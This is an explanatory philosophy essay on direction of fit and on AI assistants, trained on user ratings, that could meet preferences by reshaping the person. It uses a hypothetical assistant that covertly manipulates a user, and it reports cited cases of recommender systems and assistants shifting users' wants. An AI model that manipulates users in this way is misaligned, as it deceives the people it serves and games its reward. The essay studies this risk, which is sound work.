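# Direction of fit and AI that satisfies preferences by reshaping the person

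## Two ways to satisfy a person's wants

When a person wants something they don't have, the mismatch can end in two ways. The world can change to match the want, or the want can change to match what is, or will be, the case. Reshaping a person means causing the second kind of change. Parents, advertisers and therapists all do some of it, and people do it to themselves. It has become a concern in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because developers train many systems on signs of satisfaction, such as ratings and clicks. It can be easier to get those signs by reshaping people than by giving them what they asked for. Some reshaping looks harmless or even kind, and some looks seriously wrong. Whether a principled line divides the two is an open question.

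### The coast case

Mara lives inland and wants to live by the sea. She has an AI assistant, whose developers reward it according to a rating she gives later. She gives 10 if she has what she wants at that time, and 2 if she does not. The assistant can follow one of two plans.

Under Plan A, it looks for a job and a flat on the coast. This is hard, and it succeeds 40% of the time. Under Plan B, it leaves her where she is and works on her until she prefers living inland. It might praise the hills whenever she mentions moving, send her stories about storm damage and pass over the good listings. This succeeds 90% of the time. The expected rating of a plan, meaning the average over many repetitions, is then:

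- Plan A: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2
- Plan B: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

A system that maximises the rating picks Plan B by a wide margin. A plan that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected rating of 2 + 8*p*, so the ranking depends only on how likely each plan is to end in a match between Mara's wants and her life, not on how the match comes about. Plan A would win only if its chance of success rose above 90%. A better job-hunting assistant would therefore behave well in this case, but only while Mara remained harder to change than the housing market.

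The assistant's calculations are correct, and Mara's rating is honest. If Plan B works, she really does prefer the inland town by the time she gives the rating, and she has what she prefers.

### Desire, preference and satisfaction

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), desires commonly have several effects. For example, someone who wants tea tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps coming back to the idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

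Beliefs therefore affect how people act on their desires, but a belief is a different kind of state from a desire, because to believe something is to take it to be true already. If Mara believed that she lived by the sea, she would be wrong, but she can want to live there without being mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

Beliefs also give rise to desires. Mara may want to live by the sea for its own sake (an intrinsic desire) or as a means to something else (an instrumental one). Suppose she wants to move only because she believes that sea air will help her asthma. A doctor who truthfully tells her that it will not may end that desire without changing her underlying wish for better health. If she simply loves the sea, there is no such belief to correct. Two people can therefore lose, in different ways, what looks to an observer like the same desire.

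A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives it the form "A prefers X to Y". Such a ranking may rest on desires, values or beliefs, which is one reason we can learn little from a change in someone's preferences alone. Mara's original preferences, which she has before the assistant acts, put the coast first. Plan B succeeds if her later preferences, which she has afterwards, put the inland town first, even if she is still somewhat fond of the sea.

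People also have desires about their own desires. These are usually called second-order, or higher-order, desires, while desires for ordinary things such as a snack or a flat are first-order. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to form second-order desires is what makes us persons. In an example from the Stanford entry on desire, someone woken by a drunken reveller wants to yell at him but also wants not to act on that desire, perhaps because the reveller might respond by throwing a rock through the window. Mara could treasure her longing for the sea as part of who she is and dread losing it, or she could be sick of it and wish it would go away. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change, and two people with the same first-order desires can have completely different meta-preferences.

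In everyday speech, "satisfaction" covers both getting what one wants and feeling content. On what Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls the standard view, a desire that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so, whatever the person feels. If Mara wants to live by the sea and moves to the coast, her desire is satisfied even if a damp flat and rude neighbours make her miserable. If a drug instead makes her cheerful about staying where she is, the desire is unsatisfied, supposing she still has it.

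Ending a desire is different from satisfying it. Shaw discusses a pill that erases the desire to eat, and it seems false to say that the pill satisfies that desire. Wittgenstein made the same point against Bertrand Russell, arguing that something isn't the object of a desire just because it makes the desire go away. If a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite for an apple, it does not follow that "it was this punch that I originally wanted".

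Plan B removes Mara's desire to live by the sea and replaces it with a desire to live inland. As with the punch in the stomach, removing the original desire doesn't satisfy it, since she still doesn't live by the sea. But by the standard view, her new desire is satisfied as fully as any desire could be, and the rating of 10 is accurate. The definition of satisfaction therefore doesn't determine which ought to count, the unsatisfied desire or the satisfied one.

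It is also unclear how to describe the desire that has gone. Shaw reports a puzzle from the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley about Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire and goes to bed without eating. It sounds odd to call his earlier desire either satisfied or frustrated, so McDaniel and Bradley propose a third status for such cases, in which the desire is cancelled. Shaw thinks that the puzzle depends on different senses of "satisfied" and that no third status is needed. The question matters for Mara because it is less clear that she has a complaint if Plan B merely cancels her wish, as sleepiness cancels Tom's, than if Plan B frustrates it.

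Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting What You Want* (2019) challenges the standard view on other grounds, arguing that a person can want something even though some ways of getting it would not satisfy her desire. In their example, Millie wants to drink milk, but drinking spoiled milk would not give her what she wants. Farokhi Kakesh's *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (2023) defends the standard view against a closely related objection, that it cannot capture the specific ways in which a desire is satisfied. The dispute makes little difference to the coast case, provided that Mara's wish is spelled out. She wants a decent flat in a place where she can earn a living, so a tent on the beach would not satisfy her wish.

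Much of economics depends on this. Heathwood recounts in *Desire-fulfillment theory* that earlier welfare economists treated the satisfaction of preferences only as a sign of well-being, while later ones, such as John Harsanyi, came to see it as what well-being consists in. If that theory is right and adds nothing about where preferences come from or which ones count, it is hard to explain what Mara loses when Plan B works.

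### Where the worry about AI comes from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought this worry to a wide readership in *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was the software that selects what people see on social media. Developers typically design it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. Russell argued that the software can do better by changing users so that they become more predictable than by just learning what they like, because it can then show them items they will reliably click on. In his account, the algorithm learns to raise its reward by modifying its environment, in this case "the user's mind".

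Russell traced the trouble to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In reinforcement learning, a common form of this model, the developer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Training then searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, that maximises the expected total score. In the coast case, the score is Mara's 10 or 2. "Look for a flat" and "talk her round" are parts of two rival policies, and training favours whichever scores higher. Training can therefore lead the assistant to manipulate her without anyone programming it to, provided that her preferences respond to what it does and the score depends on the preferences she ends up with.

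Russell's claim about social media went further than this argument alone supports. He listed the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way and asked for evidence that existing ones already did. The post argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise or be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already liked. It added that introducing someone to a new video channel may change what they click on without changing what they want, since they have only learned that the channel exists. One reply noted that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications,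 which would create the incentive at least in theory, but showing an effect on users' preferences would require separate evidence.

Russell (2022) later stated the problem more generally in *If We Succeed*. He observes that human preferences are plastic and that a machine might gradually mould them "in directions that make them easier to satisfy". He compares this to culture and propaganda, which have long shaped people's preferences to suit existing power structures. He also asks whether the machine should help the person who exists now, the one who will exist in thirteen years, or some average of the two.

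This problem also affects Russell's own remedy. He proposes machines that pursue human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are and learn about them from people's behaviour. That addresses the case where an assistant is wrong about what Mara wants. But an assistant that knows her wants perfectly can still change them, and the instruction to realise her preferences doesn't specify which preferences are meant. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that one of the important unsolved problems of his approach is how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to change people's preferences.

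*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) extends the worry about news feeds to personal assistants. Its example is close to Mara's. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

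### What a principled line would have to do

A line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of satisfying someone has to get the clear cases right. Variations on Mara's situation supply a small stock of them:

- The assistant finds her a job and a flat by the sea, and she moves. This is fine.
- It wears down her wish with one-sided stories and hidden listings, without telling her, and she stays. This is not.
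- It tells her, truthfully, that the streets she likes flood most winters, and she loses interest. This is fine, although her preference has changed and the coast has not.
- She decides to stay near her sick father and asks for help to stop pining for the sea. The assistant helps her, by means she knows about and agrees to. This too is fine.
- It gets her the flat by forging a reference. This is wrong, although it leaves her wants alone and changes only the world.

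The flood warning and the request for help are counterexamples to the simplest proposal, that an assistant may change the world but not the person. The forged reference shows that even a good account of wrongful reshaping would not cover everything an assistant might do wrong.

Sorting these cases correctly is not enough, because a line could do so by luck. A limit of ten messages a month about the drawbacks of the coast might separate them, but it would be no use in answering someone who defended Plan B. That person could reasonably ask what Mara has lost, since Plan B gives her a 90% chance of a life she is glad to have, against 40% under Plan A. To answer that question, a principled line has to be based on something that matters.

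The line must also hold when the desire is reworded. Suppose someone describes Mara's original desire as wanting "to be happy where she lives". Plan B now appears to satisfy it. The line is of little use if a developer can turn a violation into a service by describing what the user wants more vaguely. Carroll and colleagues found a related problem in their own examples. In one, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, after which he wants to see more of them. His later wishes naturally seem like the product of bad influence, to be dismissed, but Carroll and colleagues could make the influence seem desirable by telling a different story about the same mathematics. They infer that the formal structure of a case may sometimes not be enough to determine what the AI should do. If so, the line has to rest on further facts about the case, such as what Mara knew or how the change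 came about, and a developer should not be able to alter those facts by retelling the story.

Finally, designers have to be able to use the line. They cannot inspect a desire directly, so they rely on ratings, messages and choices, all of which would look excellent under Plan B by the time anyone checked. If the line depended on a fact about Mara's mind that did not affect her behaviour, it might be correct as philosophy, but nobody could train or test a system against it. But a rule that is easy to state can be too blunt. A ban on ever affecting what a user wants would forbid the flood warning and a good deal of ordinary useful conversation.

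## What direction of fit means and whether it survives criticism

Direction of fit seems to provide a line of this kind. Mara's wish to live by the sea is not mistaken, as a false belief that she already does would be, so the fault supposedly lies with the facts. Plan B would then be wrong because it changes her wish, which was not at fault. This argument needs an account of direction of fit that holds for desires in general, and philosophers have been trying to supply one since the 1970s.

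### The shopper and the detective

The idea comes from a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists have "butter" on them but the man bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his list, so he can correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine". The same change would not correct the shopper's mistake, which is in what he bought. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the shopper's list is an order from his wife or one he wrote himself, which expresses an intention.

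Anscombe was writing about intentions and orders. John Searle and Mark Platts, who both credited her with the idea, extended it to desires, as Frost (2012) points out in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. Searle explained direction of fit as responsibility for fitting. He wrote that people can correct a false belief by changing the belief, but cannot correct an unfulfilled desire by simply changing the desire. A critic of Plan B would want to say something very close to this. Kissine (2007) qualifies Searle's idea by saying that the world is responsible for the misfit at least from the viewpoint of the person who has the desire, though other people may see nothing wrong with an inland town.

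Platts gave the idea its best-known wording in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). Beliefs aim at truth, so falsity is a failing in a belief and a reason to discard it. Desires aim at realisation, but being unrealised is not yet a failing in a desire or a reason to discard it, and "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires, not vice versa". This passage contains the weak claim that living inland does not by itself give Mara a reason to stop wanting the sea, and the strong claim that her situation ought to change.

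The word "crudely" hides a difficulty with the strong claim. Frost gives the example of a desire to murder someone out of mere curiosity, and there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit that desire. Platts also doubted the distinction because he suspected that all desires involve elements of belief. He did not explain what he meant by "should", and that has to be clear before we can address the separate question of whether an unmet desire gives anyone, including a helper, a reason to change the world.

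### Smith, Humberstone and Gregory

Michael Smith's definition, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), does without "should" altogether. Let *p* stand for whatever the person believes or wants to be so. Smith asks what happens when things look to that person as if *p* is not so, which he calls having a perception with the content that not-*p*. The two states then tend to behave differently:

- A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence.
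- A desire that *p* tends to endure, and it disposes the person to bring it about that *p*.

Suppose Mara wants to live by the sea, but looks out of her window and sees fields. If she had believed that she already lived by the sea, she would tend to lose that belief, but her desire to live there would tend to remain and lead her to keep looking for a home there.

Smith avoided normative terms because he planned to use the definition to analyse judgements about what people ought to do, as Law (2007) explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. He was also defending a theory of motivation that goes back to David Hume, on which beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. Direction of fit seemed to support this theory, since no single state could tend both to disappear and to persist given the same perception.

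Lloyd Humberstone (1992) looked for the difference in what people intend. In his notation, B*p* means that the person believes that *p*, W*p* means that the person wants it to be so that *p*, the sign ¬ means "not", and the stroke means "given that":

- Belief: Intend (¬B*p* / ¬*p*). The person intends not to believe that *p*, given that *p* is false.
- Desire: Intend (*p* / W*p*). The person intends that *p* be so, given that he or she wants it to be.

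These are higher-order intentions, because they concern the person's own beliefs and wants. Humberstone proposed that having such intentions is part of what makes a state a belief or a desire. But people can be alienated from their desires. Mara may long for the sea but wish the longing would go away, and so have no intention of moving. Frost reports that Humberstone acknowledged this problem and conceded that "intend" was the wrong word, but did not say what the right one was. The definition is also circular, because intentions also have a direction of fit that needs explaining.

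Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argued that Humberstone's account faces a problem similar to a standard objection to Smith's, and returned to normative terms. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the resulting definition: a mental state is a desire that P if, when P is not so, "the mental state gives you a subjective reason to make P the case". A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason from the person's own point of view. Mara may ignore her subjective reason or have stronger reasons for staying, and her desire may fade as the months pass. None of this would count against Gregory's definition, because it doesn't depend on what she will do or how long the desire will last.

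### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Smith's definition makes predictions, and *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) offers counterexamples for both belief and desire. Fred is sure that it will not rain. He sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure. Nicole grants that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God, but she still believes in God. Their beliefs do not give way as Smith's definition requires, yet it would be strange to conclude that they merely wish these things were true.

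Sobel and Copp test the desire side of the definition with a fair-weather fan. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but she changes teams often, apparently depending on who has been winning. When the 49ers do badly, her desire that they do well disappears. On Smith's definition it should have endured, which seems to imply that she never really wanted them to win and only believed that they would. Someone might reply that Sue has a lasting desire to root for the winner. Sobel and Copp answer that she can satisfy it only by forming a desire that some particular team win, and that desire disappears when the team starts losing.

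Smith suggested another way to detect awkward desires: someone who wants *p* should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with *p* as the prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and a lottery that awarded them the win would not give her that.

The pattern in Sue's case is common. Law's counterexample is adaptive preferences, which people have because other options are, or seem, out of reach. He cites Amartya Sen's report on Indian women who had apparently stopped wanting good health care because they knew they would not get it. In Frost's simpler case, someone wants a car to be red now, sees that it isn't, and stops wanting this because it is plainly impossible. They may then want the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire.

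Defenders of Smith can point out that he wrote only that desires *tend* to endure. Law asks what "tends to" could mean. It probably means that every belief has a disposition to give way, which other things can block. Sugar is soluble even when it fails to dissolve, perhaps because the water is already saturated. Similarly, Fred's belief might be disposed to give way to the sight of the clouds, while his stubbornness prevents it. "Tends to" can't just mean "usually", because Smith was trying to say what makes a state a belief or a desire, and a feature that some beliefs lack cannot be what makes them beliefs.

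Law answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which short lines added to the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. He imagines drawing the two lines on a board for his students, checking them with a metre-stick and then adding the ends. The lines now look unequal, but he still believes they are equal, and we have no reason to think that his belief has even a blocked tendency to give way. Sobel and Copp make the same point with an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

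Both of these answers concern beliefs. A defender could still hold that Sue's desire is disposed to endure and that her love of winners blocks the disposition. That might save half of the definition, but it would do little to support the argument against Plan B. If so many ordinary things can block the disposition, we can infer almost nothing from it about how long Mara will keep wanting the sea, or whether anything has gone wrong if she stops.

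### Contentment as a rival to desire

The driver on the hot road also illustrates a more general problem with Smith's definition. Facts do not remove a belief until the person takes them in, so the definition needs a mental state that brings the facts to mind. Sobel and Copp call this the introduced state, and they argue that no mental state is suitable. If the introduced state is a belief that not-*p*, the definition is circular, because it uses belief to explain what belief is. If it is only an appearance that not-*p*, the person can dismiss it, as the driver does. Requiring the person to treat the appearance as evidence doesn't help, because treating something as evidence already involves believing something about it.

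They then consider letting the introduced state be any state with the content that not-*p*. This seems to distinguish beliefs from desires in some cases. A belief that *p* tends to go when the person comes to believe that not-*p*. A desire that *p* doesn't, and it may even survive the arrival of a desire that not-*p*, since people often knowingly have conflicting desires. But if someone who wants to see Paris develops a settled contentment with not having seen it, that contentment tends to remove the desire. So a desire can also give way to a state with the opposite content.

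This objection to Smith bears most directly on Mara, because Plan B tries to produce settled contentment with living inland. If Sobel and Copp are right, contentment is an ordinary way for a desire to end, as evidence is for a belief. Someone who has come to accept never seeing Paris need not have made any error. So we cannot object to Plan B on the ground that desires, by their nature, persist until the world changes to fit them.

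### Whether normative definitions do better

Examples of desires that fade cannot refute a claim about what ought to happen. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) therefore calls Sobel and Copp's verdict premature and recommends that Hume's followers adopt a normative reading. It concedes that this may mean giving up more than they want to. Followers of Kant can accept a normative reading just as readily, so that reading no longer favours Hume's view of motivation.

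Sobel and Copp had anticipated the move in discussing a proposal by Nick Zangwill. On his proposal, a belief that *p* is a state that the perceptual experience that *p* would make rational, while a desire that *p* would by itself make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. They think this runs into the problem of the introduced state again, because people can dismiss a perceptual experience as an illusion. They also think it gets the order of explanation backwards. Murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killings that count as murder. Similarly, if beliefs should track the world, that is because of what beliefs are already like, so the norm cannot be what makes them beliefs.

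This second objection is serious for anyone who wants to define desire. It matters less here because the argument against Plan B depends only on the norm being true.

Law's criticism does more damage to that argument because it concerns the content of the norm. We should fit our beliefs to the evidence, which means giving them up when they conflict with perceptions we have no independent reason to doubt. No such rule governs desires. If I want cake and see that I have none, it doesn't follow that I ought to stop wanting it, or that I ought to go on wanting it. To decide, we would first need to know what the desire is for, and then judge it by prudence and morality rather than evidence.

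Law adds that one state can be subject to both kinds of norm. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You then have an evidential reason to drop the belief and a prudential reason to keep it, with no contradiction. Law concludes that ascribing different directions of fit to beliefs and desires only means that they are subject to different norms in different ways. On this view, any reason for Mara to keep her wish has to come from her life and what the sea would bring her, not from the mere fact that the wish is a desire.

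Gregory later went further and argued that desires may be a kind of belief. According to *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, wanting to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* is the same as believing that one has a reason to read it. Such a state has both directions of fit, but towards different things. It should fit the facts about whether there is a reason to read the book, and one should make the world fit it by reading the book. One attraction of the view is that it explains how evidence can change desires. A person who wants to vote Conservative might rationally give up the desire after seeing evidence that there are no good reasons to do so. Gregory defended the view at length in the book *Desire as Belief* (2021).

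This is still an unorthodox position. If it is right, Mara's wish to move can be mistaken. A truthful warning about floods could then correct it much as a map corrects a belief about the route, while Plan B's one-sided stories would give her misleading evidence about her reasons. The warning and the stories would differ in the quality of their evidence, and direction of fit would not be needed to explain the difference.

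### Whether the two directions mirror each other

Talk of two directions suggests a single relation, "ought to fit", which runs from mind to world in one case and from world to mind in the other. Frost argues there is no such relation. Every belief ought to be true, but no equally general requirement holds from world to mind. Anscombe describes a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to compare with his intention, and Anscombe would not say he had made a mistake in performance.

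Frost also asks us to imagine someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans and announces that the jeans ought to fit. As a criticism of the jeans, this is petulant, because such a demand makes sense only when it applies to something that can recognise it and act on it. A believer can do this for beliefs and an agent can for actions, but jeans and inland towns can't. So it is misleading to say that the world is at fault when Mara's address doesn't match her wish. Any fault must belong to someone who could have acted differently, and her desire alone doesn't determine who that is.

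Frost notes that Smith's definition is also lopsided. It gives beliefs one feature, the tendency to give way to contrary perceptions, and desires two, the tendency to endure despite them and the power to move someone to act. Smith did not rule out a state that gives way but moves the person to act for as long as it lasts. Philosophers call such hybrids "besires", and Sue's support for the 49ers looks like one.

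The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum also doubts that direction of fit can define belief and desire. He thinks it is best understood as a difference between the ideals that guide reasoning about what is true and those that guide reasoning about what to do, but he sees no way to state that difference without circularity. He also thinks that Anscombe's story draws on several intuitions that the literature has conflated. He doesn't think direction of fit explains even the shopper and the detective, whose mistakes he attributes to two different kinds of faulty inference.

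Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, tries to repair the notion instead. Assuming or fantasising that something is so, like believing it, involves representing it as being so. But nobody has to revise a fantasy because it is false. Archer infers that whether a state should change depends on its aim, while its direction of fit is the kind of inference in which it can figure. The statement "The office door is shut", together with "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", implies that Professor Smith is away. The conclusion no longer follows if the command "Shut the office door!" replaces the first statement. Beliefs, assumptions and fantasies resemble that statement in this respect, and desires resemble the command.

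This may well be a better theory of direction of fit, but it doesn't help against Plan B. The argument against Plan B relied on a claim about which side should change when mind and world do not match, and this theory drops that claim.

### Fit in degrees

Direction of fit can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a robot designed to shake hands starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and a single parameter sets how far it revises that expectation when it meets a human hand. If the parameter is low, the robot keeps its expectation and grips forcefully, so the hand has to give way. If the parameter is high, the robot revises its expectation completely and its handshake is passive and weak. In between, the robot and the hand each adjust somewhat to the other. The expectation therefore works like a desire when the parameter is low and like a belief when it is high.

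The robot example isn't evidence about human psychology, but people's wants often seem to change in this partial way. After a year of looking at flats she can't afford, Mara might come to want a town with a lake. It would be hard to tell whether the world had changed to fit her wish or her wish had changed to fit the world.

*Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* (Jacobson-Horowitz, 2006) suggests classifying mixed cases by their dominant direction of fit, arguing that an attitude may have both directions but only the dominant one determines its character and function. We could then still call Mara's wish a desire even though it adjusts a little to the world. But on a continuous scale one direction may dominate only slightly, and it is hard to see why something as serious as the wrongness of reshaping a person should begin at that point.

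Another option is to look at the whole person. Brown (2023), in *Group belief and direction of fit*, describes a view on which someone counts as a believer if their states are mostly sensitive to evidence. Fred can then have one stubborn belief and still count as a believer. On a similar view of desire, Sue would count as a desirer as long as most of her desires last long enough to guide what she does. So would Mara after Plan B, since she would have lost one desire and kept thousands.

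### Mistakes without a law

Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance survives Frost's rejection of direction of fit. In her example, a person says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. The person need not have a false belief about which button is which. A clumsy thumb is enough, and the mistake is then in what the person did. Sobel and Copp accept that the metaphor can give an intuitive sense of how belief and desire differ, and Law accepts that different norms apply to them. Their criticisms do not refute Platts's weak claim that being false is a failing in a belief but being unmet is not a failing in a desire.

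This difference concerns what counts as a mistake. It doesn't imply any law about how desires behave, so a desire can fade, adapt or give way to contentment and still have been a desire. An unmet desire also doesn't always mean that someone has made a mistake. Frost points out that a person with an unwelcome desire to murder makes no mistake by failing to fulfil it, and that a mistake becomes possible only once the person decides to act. Similarly, if Mara merely wishes she lived by the sea, she makes no mistake by staying where she is.

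It is different if she has told the assistant to find her a flat on the coast. She is then like the wife who wrote the shopping list, and the assistant is like the shopper. If it left her inland and recorded the job as done, it would be like the shopper changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list to match his basket. But Plan B is more like a shopper who first rings home and talks his wife into wanting margarine. She changes the list herself and he buys what is on it, so the list and the basket agree. By Anscombe's test he has made no mistake, whatever he said to persuade her.

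## Whether an unmet desire is a reason to change the world

The shopper who talks his wife into wanting margarine brings home everything on her list. If he has still let her down, it must have something to do with the wish for butter that she no longer has. Someone who thinks that direction of fit separates good help from bad could argue that her wish called for butter, and that changing her mind was not a way of answering it. Applied to any desire, the argument has three steps:

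1. When a desire and the world do not match, the failing is the world's.
2. Whoever undertakes to satisfy a desire must mend the failing where it lies.
3. So reshaping the person does not satisfy the desire.

The conclusion is true, but it is much weaker than an objection to Plan B needs to be.

### Testing the three steps

Frost objected to the first premise on the grounds that an inland town cannot be at fault for anything. A defender can answer this objection by weakening the premise to the claim that nothing is wrong with Mara's wish when it does not match where she lives.

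Even the softer version doesn't hold for every desire. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, discusses a man imagined by John Rawls who prefers to spend his life counting the blades of grass on different lawns, even though he knows he could make great progress in a useful part of mathematics instead. If someone paves over his lawns, it is far from obvious that the paving is the main thing to put right. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about changes of desire, offers a theory that would explain this. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so fearing something harmless is a mistake. On this theory, desire similarly represents its object as good, so wanting something that isn't good is a mistake. Philosophers call an attitude that suits its object "fitting", and an unfitting desire has something wrong with it whether or not the world matches it.

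A defender could limit the first premise to fitting desires. Mara's wish to live by the sea would count as fitting, but so would the wish to live inland that Plan B gives her, since neither is odd.

The second premise covers only those who undertake to satisfy a particular desire, as a letting agent does. A friend or a doctor usually takes on something broader, such as helping Mara's life go well, and may do that by talking her out of a bad idea. Which of them the assistant resembles depends on what Mara asked for and what it was supposed to do, not on the nature of desire. If she told it to find her a flat and it didn't, she can complain that it failed to do its job. But she could make the same complaint about an accountant who failed to file her tax return, whether or not she felt any desire to file one.

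The conclusion already follows from the standard view of satisfaction, without the premises, but it is harder to say what follows from the conclusion. After Plan B, Mara's original wish is unsatisfied, though it isn't frustrated in the ordinary sense, because nobody is now going without something they want. Her lost wish could be like a bill that was burnt, which the customer still owes, or like a bill the creditor forgave, which the customer no longer owes. Both bills go unpaid, and the three steps don't tell us which one her wish resembles. To object to Plan B, a defender of the argument has to add that there is more reason to satisfy Mara's desire than to end it.

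### Why satisfying desires might matter

One place to look for that reason is in what is good for Mara. Parfit sorts theories of what makes someone's life go best into three kinds:

- Hedonistic theories: the best life for someone is the happiest one.
- Desire-fulfilment theories: the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires, taken over the whole of it.
- Objective list theories: some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge and being a good parent, and the bad ones being deceived or manipulated.

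An objective list theorist could condemn Plan B directly, because manipulation might be on the list of bads, and that verdict would not depend on desires' direction of fit. A hedonist would have to approve of Plan B if it made Mara happier. The argument from direction of fit seems best suited to desire-fulfilment theories, since on these theories it matters whether the world matches what people want.

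The simplest of them, which Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, counts every desire a person has. He rejects it with an example in which he meets a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of the recovery. It isn't plausible that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. He therefore moves to the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, even if the person never learns whether they were fulfilled. If he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, then deception is bad for him even if he never finds out.

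On the Success Theory, then, Plan B harms Mara in a way that her rating leaves out, provided that she wants nobody to deceive her, because the assistant hid good listings from her. An assistant could carry out Plan B without this harm by reshaping her openly. The harm must also be weighed against the benefit of satisfying her desire about where she lives, which the Success Theory counts too.

If having our desires satisfied is good for us, the theory seems to give us as much reason to fit our wants to the world as to fit the world to our wants. Dale Dorsey discusses this puzzle in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), where "prudential" reasons are those that come from a person's own good. The puzzle is awkward for anyone who defends a line between these two remedies, because the theory that explains why an unmet desire matters also seems to favor changing the desire when that is easier.

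### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine* turns the puzzle into a thought experiment modeled on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experience a person wants. Most people think that plugging into Nozick's machine would not be good for them, which is a well-known problem for hedonism. The desire machine instead leaves the world as it is and performs minor neurosurgery on the person, who then wants everything that actually happens.

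People come out of the desire machine with no frustrations and no motive to change anything, and they slide into "a pitiable lethargy". A desire-fulfilment theory can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, because the people inside it don't really get what they wanted. That explanation fails for the desire machine, because its customers have more satisfied desires than anyone else alive.

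Plan B is a desire machine for a single wish. It is less alarming because Mara keeps her other ambitions and doesn't become lethargic. It is also harder to object to, because much of what is repellent about the machine is the kind of person it produces.

There seem to be two ways to judge a change of desire, and *The Desire Machine* finds both unsatisfactory. The first is to use the desires the person had before the change. Someone who stops wanting a thing usually stops trying to get it, which makes it less likely to happen, so almost every change is a loss by the earlier desires. By this standard, people who gave up their childhood plan to become an astronaut made a serious mistake.

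The second way uses the desires the person has afterwards. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire favours the future in which the person has it, so some other consideration has to decide between them. An obvious one is that woodworking is easier to arrange. But if an easily satisfied desire is better than a difficult one, a desire the world already satisfies is best, and the machine supplies only desires of that kind. Mara's assistant used the same reasoning when it compared a 90% chance of success with a 40% chance.

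### Coherence and fitting desires

Desire theorists could try to rule out the machine by requiring that changes of desire make a person's desires more coherent. It is incoherent, for example, to want both something and its opposite, or to want an end but not the means to it. A change would be rational if it reduced such tensions. The desires the machine produces may be coherent with one another, but they do not coherently extend the person's original desires.

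*The Desire Machine* raises three difficulties for this answer. When people make their beliefs more coherent, new observations keep tying the result to the world, but nothing obviously does this for desires. Dorsey proposed in 2010 that people's judgements about the quality of the lives they have actually lived could do so, though he was writing about beliefs about what is valuable, not about desires. *The Desire Machine* replies that people who had been through the machine would judge their lives to be excellent, and that each person has only one life to judge from.

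The second difficulty is that coherence sometimes rules out too much and sometimes too little. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones they had at five, yet nothing has gone wrong. Someone with no desires at all is coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia cohered with his other desires. The third difficulty is that even if coherence shows that nobody should enter the machine, a desire theory would still imply that life is better for those who have been through it. A theory based on people's own good would then, strangely, imply that they should turn down the better life.

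Coherence seems to forbid the machine's change because it happens all at once. Plan B adds a practical difficulty because the assistant works on Mara over months and can start from what she already likes, such as quiet streets and walking. Each small change could follow coherently from the one before, even though the whole series takes her a long way from the sea.

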